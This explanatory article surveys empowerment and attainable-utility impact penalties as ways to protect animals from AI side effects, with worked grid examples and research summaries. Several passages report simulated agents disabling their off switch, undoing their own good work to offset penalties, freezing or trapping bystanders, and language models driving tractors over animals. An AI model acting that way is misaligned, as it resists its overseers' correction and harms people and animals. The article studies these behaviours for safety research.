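# Empowerment and attainable utility as measures of an animal's options in AI impact penalties

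## Impact penalties and animals that cannot state their goals

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's task reward when its action damages something the task description left out. It is one way to address negative side effects. Someone who builds a cleaning robot might reward it for clean floors but forget to mention a vase or a cat in its path. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers look for a general quantity that falls when the robot does damage, and reduce the robot's reward when that quantity falls.

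One family of impact penalties measures options, meaning what somebody could bring about from the present situation, whether or not they do. A designer can ask a person what they were planning, but an animal has no way to answer. *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, a paper by Peter Singer, Soenke Ziesche and two co-authors, argues more broadly that alignment proposals follow human intentions, preferences or values and largely disregard animals. Singer, Ziesche and their colleagues want AI systems to prevent harm to animals, at least where doing so has no significant downside.

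Because animals cannot state their goals, a penalty that protects an animal's options needs a proxy for those options. The two main candidates are empowerment, which measures how much an animal's actions can change what it later senses, and attainable utility, which measures how well it could reach a set of goals. Nearly all the mathematics behind these measures concerns humans or simulated agents.

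### A hedgehog, a robot and some vocabulary

A hedgehog stands at (0,0) on an open grid. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. Its nest is two cells west at (-2,0), water is two cells east at (2,0), and a feeding bed is two cells north at (0,2). There is only lawn to the south.

A garden robot shares the ground with the hedgehog. It can do nothing, build a long fence directly north of the hedgehog, build the same fence directly south of it, or run a loud tool. The northern fence cuts the hedgehog off from its food, and the southern one cuts it off from grass. The tool's noise hurts the hedgehog but blocks none of its paths.

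Researchers usually describe a scene like this as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the hedgehog, the robot and any fences. An *action* is a move available in that state, and its result may depend partly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every state. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after a step. Rewards encode the task, so the robot might get 3 points for finishing a fence.

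The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to that policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over random outcomes, and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards at the coming steps. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a factor between 0 and 1, which is called *discounting*. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps counts as about 0.35.

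Somebody wrote the robot's reward function, but nobody can look up the hedgehog's, so any "value function" attributed to the hedgehog is part of a model of it.

### The penalty and its baseline

Write O(s) for the hedgehog's options in state s, however one measures them. The penalised reward is then

task reward − λ · max(0, O(baseline) − O(outcome))

The outcome is the state after the robot's action. The baseline is the state it is compared with, usually what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The weight λ sets how many points the robot loses for each unit of options the hedgehog loses.

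As a crude illustration, let O be the number of cells the hedgehog could occupy after one step, which is five on open ground. The northern fence cuts it to four. If the fence earns 3 points and λ is 2, the robot nets 1 point and builds. At λ = 4 it would net −1, so it doesn't build. The penalty's effect depends almost entirely on the choice of O, though. With this one, the calculation is the same for the southern fence, and the loud tool incurs no penalty.

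The penalty also depends on the baseline used to measure impact. The simplest baseline is the initial state, but if the water dries up in a July drought, the robot is penalised for a change it didn't cause. Comparing with a world in which the robot had done nothing since the start avoids this. The stepwise inaction baseline instead compares with a world in which the robot did nothing in only the latest step. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good effects of its own work.

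Offsetting is also the clearest reason to count only losses. The max(0, …) in the formula ignores any gain in options. Other penalties take the absolute value of the difference, so they penalize a gain as much as a loss. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, presents two well-known measures as instances of one formula that allows either choice. Relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachable states, uses the loss-only form, and attainable utility usually uses the absolute value.

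Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the two forms in simulation. In one test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the belt carries it to destruction. An absolute-value penalty with the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for leaving the vase intact, because the vase would have been destroyed if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Under the same rule, a robot rewarded for rescuing a hedgehog stuck in a drain would have a reason to put the hedgehog back afterwards.

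Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents under a loss-only penalty disabled their off switch, while agents under the absolute-value penalty did not. An agent that nobody can switch off can do more, and a loss-only penalty does not penalize gains. But those tests measured the agent's own options. When O measures the hedgehog's options, neither penalty counts a gain in the robot's power unless it affects the hedgehog, so a designer who worries about off switches needs a separate safeguard for them.

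### Paying attention to what others can still do

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what an action rules out from the AI agent's own perspective. This is the wrong perspective for the hedgehog, because a robot that can drive round a fence or open a gate in it loses little by building one, even if the hedgehog cannot get past.

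Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, moved the measurement to others, and their work is the natural starting point for animals. Their agent acts first, and others act once it has finished. When it reaches its final state s′, it receives an extra reward proportional to

Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here each V is a possible value function for whoever comes next, and P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to it. The formula doesn't require specifying how many others there are, since the different Vs may belong to different individuals or be different guesses about one individual. This makes it attractive when we have several hypotheses about an animal's goals.

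The 2021 paper also has a version that ignores improvements. It replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. Since

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′))

and V(s₀) is fixed before the agent does anything, this is the loss-only penalty again, with the initial state as baseline and one loss for each V. If thirst and hunger have separate value functions, the robot cannot pay for a lost feeding bed with a second water bowl. If a single V covers both, it can. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede as much: the best policy may still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it.

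They tested the approach in Craft World, a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft. In the simultaneous version two agents enter by the same door, and each has to fetch wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in the factory and leave. Each step costs a point. There is one key, and an agent that can never get it loses a further 100 points. The second agent follows a fixed policy. The first one learns, and on top of its own reward it receives a share α₂ of the second agent's expected reward. (The distribution runs over reward functions here, because the two agents work side by side and the second collects its rewards along the way.)

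| Share α₂ | What the first agent learns to do | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| about 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | waits and lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second agent's from −123 to −33. That 90-point gain outweighs the first agent's loss once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Some harms are so much larger than the agent's benefit from causing them that even slight concern for the victim prevents them, which helps animals in those cases.

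It holds only to the extent that the figure of 90 is correct. The experimenters had written both reward functions, so the first agent had the correct figure for what a returned key was worth to the second. If it had put that benefit at half a point, it would not have returned the key at any α₂ below 2. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they did not address how to acquire a realistic distribution, though they mention observing the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible methods. The peer-reviewed version, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), adds a warning that an inaccurate distribution may encourage harmful behaviour.

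The main difficulty with animals is that they cannot state their goals, and crowdsourcing does not solve this because the crowd consists of people. Both versions also raise the problem that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and the mathematics does not fix how to convert a hedgehog's rewards into a robot's. The 2022 paper mentions wildlife once, in an example where a deer eats the vegetables and the acting agent might build a fence to keep it out.

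### What an animal cannot tell the robot

Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, goes through the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of six things an AI system might follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or wellbeing, and values. A hedgehog gives no instructions. It could express its intentions only through some form of self-report, which Ziesche thinks is difficult unless AI systems find ways to communicate with animals. That leaves its behaviour as a guide to its preferences and its body as a guide to its wellbeing.

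Animal welfare researchers already use both behavioral and physiological evidence. They record what animals strive for and what they avoid, score facial expressions for pain in some species, and measure stress through hormones. Physiological methods are more developed for farm animals and pets than for wild animals, for which a camera trap is often the only source of data. Microchips provide more data, but someone has to catch the animal first, which is stressful for it.

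Ziesche's main proposal is to give AI systems raw data instead of human conclusions, because people have an interest in meat, milk and land and may read the evidence to suit themselves. The worry about bias is fair, but the AI systems would still have to interpret the data. A hedgehog that stays out of the northern part of the garden may dislike it, may never have found it, or may have smelled a badger there.

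Animals also cannot tell a designer when a robot has made a mistake, which is perhaps a worse problem than their inability to give instructions. If a robot fences off a person's path, the person can complain and the designer can revise the model. A hedgehog cut off from food by the same fence goes hungry out of sight, so nobody corrects the robot's estimate of the hedgehog's options.

One response is to stop trying to learn the actual goals. Heitzig and Potham do this for humans, with a measure that covers a wide range of possible goals without guessing which ones a person holds. The measure still requires models of how the person would pursue each goal and how the world works. For the list of human goals, they look to large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text by and about people. Animals have written no such text. The approach removes the need to ask an animal what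 it wants today, but someone must still specify what animals of its kind could want and how they would go about getting it.

### Why the robot cannot simply imagine being the animal

One shortcut is for the robot to use itself as a model of the animal. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a learning agent that models another agent this way. It constructs a state in which the two have swapped places and estimates the value of that state from its own experience. When it chooses an action, it combines this estimate with the value it expects for itself, and a selfishness weight sets how much each counts.

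The first test put a robot in a grid with a simulated cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in working order. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They still learned to survive, but more slowly, because harming the cat removed the only danger from the grid.

The shortcut works there because a collision is bad for both parties. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge its limit, noting that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, "unlike a cat". In the hedgehog's cell, the garden robot would value a charging socket, if there were one, but place no value on the nest, the water or the feeding bed. It would rate the northern fence as no worse than the southern one, and it would not count the loud tool as a harm unless its designers had given it a penalty for noise.

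Differences in ability cause the same trouble even when the goals match. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran kitchen simulations in which the next cook had a nut allergy. An agent that judged the future by its own abilities cleaned the kitchen in one step, which left the next cook unable to work there. An agent that used the next cook's value function spent two steps disinfecting, and the next cook lost no time.

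For cases where empathy fails, Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal that it has suffered a large negative reward, but with a real animal, someone has to decide what counts as that signal.

### What researchers have tried near animals

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used empowerment or attainable utility as a penalty to protect real animals.

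In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026), nine language models drove tractors through a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Kill rates ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. Five of the six reasoning models stayed under 6% when their instructions listed morality among the things scored, and all six rose above 84% when that line was removed. The paper cites reachability and attainable-utility penalties as precursors but tests neither. Its results are still a reason to want something like them, because concern for animals that depends on one line of a prompt is easily lost.

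Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *CineWild*, come closer to a working penalty. Their controller for a filming drone penalizes flying near an animal, entering its field of view and moving jerkily. In simulation, the drone spent 2.5% of the time in a tiger's view, compared with 74.7% for a controller with only a safety distance and a zoom lens. These penalties concern disturbance, so they apply to the loud tool but not to fences. The hardware trial used a lion puppet because the researchers judged controlled experiments with live wildlife infeasible. A human pilot carried out the drone's movements.

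In *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025) use the behaviour of real animals as a substitute for a verbal report. Their software watches drone video of zebras, giraffes and wild horses, computes the share of the group with heads raised, and alerts the operator when that share passes a threshold. In four of seven recorded missions the animals fled, on average 51 seconds after the software first detected raised vigilance. Kline and colleagues accept that, because the footage was old, it cannot show whether an earlier retreat would have kept the animals calm. The meaning of the signal also depends on how used the animals are to people. They put the right threshold at about half the group for animals used to people and about a fifth for animals that are not.

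## Empowerment as a count of what an animal can bring about

Counting cells was a fair way to count options in the garden example because every move succeeded and the hedgehog could tell all the cells apart. Real animals slip, misjudge gaps and fail to notice changes. Empowerment extends the count to these cases using information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. It treats an animal's actions as the message sent and its later sensations as the signal received.

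### Bits, channels and the definition

The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X measures how much there is to find out about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and entropy is measured in bits. If the hedgehog is equally likely to be in any of four cells, the entropy of its position is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it. If it is certain to be in its nest, the entropy is 0.

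*Conditional entropy*, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after somebody learns X. Subtracting it from the entropy of Y gives the *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let X be the hedgehog's move and Y its position afterwards. If moves always succeed, the move determines the position, so H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(Y). In a sealed crate, the position is the same whatever the hedgehog tries, so the mutual information is 0.

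Mutual information also depends on habit. A hedgehog that walks west nine times out of ten leaves little to find out, even on open ground. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce:

C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions for X

What remains depends only on the channel, meaning the probability with which each input leads to each output.

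Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied this to agents with bodies. Their *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's next n actions to what it senses after the last of them:

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s), over all probability distributions for Aⁿ

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, Sₙ is the sensory state n steps from now, and s is the agent's starting situation. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) calls this version of empowerment context-dependent and contrasts it with a context-free version that does not distinguish between situations. A penalty needs the context-dependent version because the penalty compares a garden with a fence to the same garden without one.

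An animal's actions must cause its sensations, not just coincide with them, to count toward its empowerment. A hedgehog comes out as the evening cools, so its outings predict the temperature but don't affect it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action freely and observing what follows. This is easy in a simulation but hard with a wild hedgehog. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) point out in *Keep Your Options Open* that observation alone is sometimes enough, for instance when the observer can see the whole state of the system at every step, but nobody watching a wild animal can see that much.

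To compute a hedgehog's empowerment, a designer needs a list of its possible actions, the probability that each sequence of them leads to each outcome from where it stands, and a judgement about which outcomes it can tell apart. The designer does not need to know what the hedgehog wants. The result can vary considerably with the number of steps and the senses the designer assumes.

### Why Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv left goals out

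Klyubin and colleagues were dissatisfied with utility functions, the formulas that define which situations an artificial system should prefer, because designers have to write a new one for every system and task. Animals seem to manage with something more general, and the researchers looked for it in a few examples in their 2005 paper. A bacterium with more sugar around it survives longer and can reach more places. A chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates. A person with more money can do more things. Players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available.

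Counting the available moves isn't enough, because several moves may have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it. This agent has no control, and its empowerment is 0. Channel capacity accounts for both duplicate and unreliable moves in one formula, without anyone having to decide what the moves are for.

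The bacterium and the chimpanzee are illustrations, but the experiments in both 2005 papers used simulated agents on grids. In one experiment, an agent could move one cell at a time across an endless plane, and its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Adding an immovable box lowered this to as little as 5.86 bits near the box, because the box blocked some paths. This happened without anyone programming in that obstacles are bad, which is encouraging for a penalty that has to account for fences, ditches and parked machinery its designer never thought of.

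A stronger claim is that evolution has produced animals that act as if they were maximising their empowerment whenever they have nothing more specific to do. Salge and colleagues list this among the hypotheses behind the research and say that the work so far does not settle it. An impact penalty doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because a loss of empowerment can be a useful warning sign even if the hedgehog doesn't seek empowerment.

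Empowerment is measured in bits for any animal, which also eases the problem of mismatched reward scales. We can compare a hedgehog's figure with a hen's, although a bit may not be worth the same to both animals.

### The hedgehog's two moves

When every action has one certain result, H(Sₙ|Aⁿ) is 0 and only the entropy of the outcome is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so Salge and colleagues arrive at a very simple formula for this case:

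Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach in n steps)

On an open grid, a hedgehog that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 13 cells in two steps. It has 25 possible two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. Each cell counts only once, so the hedgehog's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

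A long fence directly to the north puts four of those cells out of reach. Nine remain, so the hedgehog's empowerment falls by 0.53 bits to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The same fence directly to the south also removes four cells and lowers empowerment by the same amount, although only the northern fence cuts the hedgehog off from the feeding bed.

Suppose, as before, that a finished fence earns the robot 3 points. The robot builds neither fence once λ exceeds about 5.7 points per bit. As with the one-step count, no value of λ makes the robot build one fence but not the other, and the loud tool incurs no penalty. The formula contains no goals, so control that serves no goal counts as much as control over food.

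Because empowerment is a logarithm, the loss depends on the proportion of options removed, so going from 13 cells to 9 lowers it as much as going from 130 to 90. An animal in a pen with only two distinguishable places loses one bit when somebody closes one off, nearly twice what the free hedgehog loses when a fence takes away four of its 13 cells. It seems right that the last few options should count for more.

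The scale seems to penalize death too lightly. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which brings its empowerment to 0. Killing the hedgehog then lowers its empowerment by 3.70 bits, about seven times the loss from a fence. If the designer picks the smallest λ that prevents the robot from building a fence worth 3 points, the penalty for killing the hedgehog is about 21 points, so the robot would kill it to complete a task worth 25. To prevent this, the designer has to add a separate rule against killing or set λ so high that the robot can hardly build anything.

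### When moves can fail

When moves are unreliable, the logarithm formula no longer holds, and calculating empowerment requires finding the probability distribution over actions that gives the highest mutual information. The standard method is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which starts with a guess and improves it in rounds.

Take a hedgehog in front of a loose garden gate, with one step to consider. It can stay, in which case it certainly remains on this side. Or it can push, which gets it through half the time. The algorithm goes like this:

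1. Give each action the same probability: ½ for staying and ½ for pushing.
2. Work out how often each outcome would then occur. The hedgehog ends up on this side with probability ¾ and on the far side with probability ¼.
3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes depart from that overall mixture, using d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. Staying scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. Pushing scores 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208.
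4. Average the scores, weighting each by the probability of its action. This gives 0.311 bits, the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Staying rises to 0.536 and pushing falls to 0.464. Go back to step 2.

| Round | Probability of pushing | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
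| 1 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions score 0.322, so further reweighting changes nothing. Pushing gets the smaller share because its result is less reliable.

A gate that always opened would give the hedgehog 1 bit of empowerment, and a jammed gate gives it 0. A robot that jams the loose gate therefore reduces the hedgehog's empowerment by 0.32 bits, and jamming a reliable gate reduces it by 1 bit. Counting reachable places would miss this difference, because the count is two for either gate before it is jammed.

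*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring the situation, so the 0.4 is not a forecast of how often the hedgehog will push. The paper also uses a broader definition of empowerment, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. Klyubin's original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, which leaves out a real hedgehog's ability to notice that it has failed at the gate and try again. Salge and colleagues suspected that including such feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require much more computation.

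Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation even without feedback. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. The hedgehog has 25 possible sequences for two steps and almost ten million for ten. On a grid where moves are reliable, one can count the reachable cells instead of going through the sequences. When moves are noisy, an exact calculation has to score every sequence.

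### What the animal can do and what it does

Empowerment does not depend on how an animal behaves. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of the body. If a hedgehog never crosses an open lawn in daylight, the lawn still counts fully toward its empowerment because it could walk there.

*Effective empowerment* uses the same mutual information as empowerment, I(Aⁿ; Sₙ | s), but computes it under the behaviour that a model attributes to the animal instead of maximising over behaviours. It can never exceed empowerment, because the modelled behaviour is one of those over which the maximum is taken. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the maximum *potential empowerment* and remark that researchers sometimes conflate the two. They compare a hiker standing on a peak, from which many trails lead down,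 with a hiker walking down one of them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains assistants for simulated humans, uses the effective version for the practical reason that the data contain only what people did, not what they might have done under a more powerful policy. Camera traps and tracking collars also record only what animals did, so the same reasoning applies fairly well to them.

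It comes at a price. An animal's actions cannot carry more information than there is uncertainty about them, so effective empowerment is never greater than the entropy of the actions. If the model predicts every move, effective empowerment is 0, however free the animal is. The garden shows how much depends on the model:

| How the model has the hedgehog behave over two steps | No fence | Northern fence | Southern fence |
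|---|---|---|---|
| No model: the maximum over all behaviours (empowerment) | 3.70 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Picks one of its five actions at random each time | 3.54 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Heads for nest, water or food with equal probability, and chooses between nest and water if it can't get to the food | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| The same, but keeps pushing at a fence that blocks the way to food | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
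| Always walks to its nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third model singles out the northern fence, because it includes information about the food. The fourth includes the same information, but its hedgehog pushes north twice when it wants food and ends up where it started. That outcome still differs from reaching the nest or the water, so there are three outcomes as before, and the loss is 0 even though the animal goes hungry. In the last row, the robot could wall off everything except the nest without incurring a penalty.

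In some settings it makes sense to ignore predictable behaviour. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the code that a language model could easily predict and to stop where the programmer had a choice to make. Programmers lose nothing when someone else types their boilerplate, and in a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. But a hedgehog that walks to the same feeding bed every evening is predictable because it needs the food, so a low empowerment figure is a poor reason to treat its path as dispensable.

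Effective empowerment can rise when an animal is worse off. Suppose the hedgehog that always walks to its nest hears the loud tool and bolts two cells in one of four directions at random. Its actions now carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits instead of none. A loss-only penalty would not apply here, and an objective that rewarded effective empowerment would encourage frightening the hedgehog.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents in general. They define *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, and show that an agent's plasticity and effective empowerment over the same stretch of time together cannot exceed a fixed limit. At the extreme, an agent whose actions are purely responses to its surroundings has no effective empowerment. An animal that reacts to every sound may therefore score low because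 it is alert, even if no one has taken its options away.

### Bystanders who lose out to somebody else's assistant

The garden robot works for a gardener, and the hedgehog is a bystander. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies this arrangement of user, assistant and bystander. Its bystanders are simulated people, and it doesn't discuss animals, but its definition of harm is close to what an impact penalty for animals would need.

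Let J be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The *bystander disempowerment* that an assistant causes is

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above 0. The reference assistant plays the part of the baseline.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. An action is a *tradeoff* if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, both relative to the reference assistant. Let η be the extra amount of such actions that the trained assistant takes, again with later steps discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If ηδ > ε, the bystander loses overall. With η = 4 and δ = 0.5 bits, for example, the bystander is worse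 off unless it gains at least 2 bits elsewhere. The proof is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on how often the robot helps the gardener at the hedgehog's expense, however many chances it has to do so.

The experiments took place on 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal, then received a new goal elsewhere. Boxes hemmed in the user at the start so that the assistant had something useful to do. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained every assistant in two ways: to maximise the user's effective empowerment, or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up disempowered.

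| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants were not always worse. The choice of objective made a large difference for two types of assistant, but no significant difference for the two that had to stand next to a box to move it. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The assistant that maximised empowerment calculated the user's prospects assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less reason to freeze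 the bystander.

The harm took different forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant left it there. A penalty with an inaction baseline would not penalize the assistant in that last case, since the bystander would have been just as trapped if the assistant had done nothing.

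These experiments compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random, rather than with one that did nothing. If the random assistant used every action available to it, then in the last row it also sometimes froze the bystander, which lowered the standard the trained assistant had to meet. This may account for some of the drop to 27%. The percentages also measure only how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much it lost.

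The estimate of empowerment also departs from the definition. During training, the user and bystander followed the shortest path to their goals. To measure the bystander's empowerment, however, the published algorithm tries each possible first action, has everyone move at random for the next two steps, and records where the bystander ends up. If the estimate had used the bystander's real behaviour, almost every move would have been predictable, leaving almost no effective empowerment to lose. Random movement avoids this problem and would be just as easy to use for a hedgehog. But the estimate then describes an animal that wanders aimlessly, and as the table for the garden showed, the southern fence reduces such an animal's empowerment as much as the northern one does.

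As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They ran it on 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Bystanders earned more reward and users earned less. This objective is stronger than an impact penalty because it rewards the assistant for improving the bystander's position as well as for not damaging it. Yang and colleagues did not test a version that counts only losses.

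Yang and colleagues weighted the user and bystander equally for convenience, and say there is no ground truth about whom to put first. They add that the method may assume unrealistic knowledge of what each bystander can do. Their simulated people could take a few known actions on a grid. To apply the method to a hedgehog, someone would first have to find out which gaps it can squeeze through and which walls it can climb.

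## Attainable utility over randomly sampled goals

Attainable utility is the value an agent could obtain from a situation if it pursued a given goal, whereas empowerment doesn't involve goals. A designer who doesn't know which goal matters can draw several at random, calculate the attainable utility of each, and penalize actions that change these values. Researchers developed this method to protect an AI agent's own abilities and tested it on simulated agents in grids.

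### How the penalty works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, named the method *attainable utility preservation*. They considered a designer who writes a flawed reward function, sees what goes wrong and corrects it. If a factory robot has already smashed the equipment, the correction comes too late. They wanted the robot to preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward function until someone writes it.

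The penalty uses *Q-values*. Qᵢ(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals. The agent then receives

task reward − λ · penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

The division turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could attain by waiting, so the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent waits, and an action would lower one to 4 and raise the other to 12. The penalty before division is 6 + 2 = 8 and the divisor is 20, so at λ = 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.27 points.

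### Five gridworlds and thirty random goals

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, four of them from earlier work. The agent could move in four directions or wait. It earned 1 point for its task. If it caused a particular side effect, the researchers took 2 points off its score, a deduction it could not observe. Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. By default the agent had 30 such goals, and it learned their Q-values over 6,000 practice episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000.

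| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Penalty, learning by trial and error | Penalty, planning nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a pacing human | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passes | passes | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | passes | passes | passes |

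The agent had to plan ahead to detect the effect of disabling the off switch, because that effect is delayed. Disabling the switch now looks almost the same as waiting one step, since the agent could still disable it at the next step. The planning agent compared where each choice would lead several steps later, by which time an agent that waited would have been shut down.

As few as five random goals were enough to protect the crate. If the values of different goals were unrelated, it would probably take a huge number of random draws to get a goal about crates. Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that these values tend to rise and fall together.

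Of these cases, the pacing human is the most like an animal. Bumping into the human removed them from the grid, so the agent could no longer reach any state with the human in it, and the random goals had assigned value to those states. The same penalty would discourage a garden robot from running over a hedgehog, but it would also discourage running over a flowerpot for much the same reason.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used simpler random goals, each of which was to reach a single state, with all states equally likely. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent without the extra reward for future tasks left all three in positions it could not undo. An agent that estimated the value of future tasks with a neural network left about one box in such a position on average. But when the researchers left out the baseline, the agent took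 sushi off a conveyor belt before a human could eat it, because eating the sushi would rule out future tasks that involved it. A garden robot with the same objective might keep the hedgehog from eating its food.

Krakovna and colleagues also found a gap in the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, since the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A robot that has opened a garden gate would likewise have no reason to close it before a badger comes in.

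### SafeLife and a single goal

The five grids had at most dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. This time they used only one auxiliary goal.

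| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
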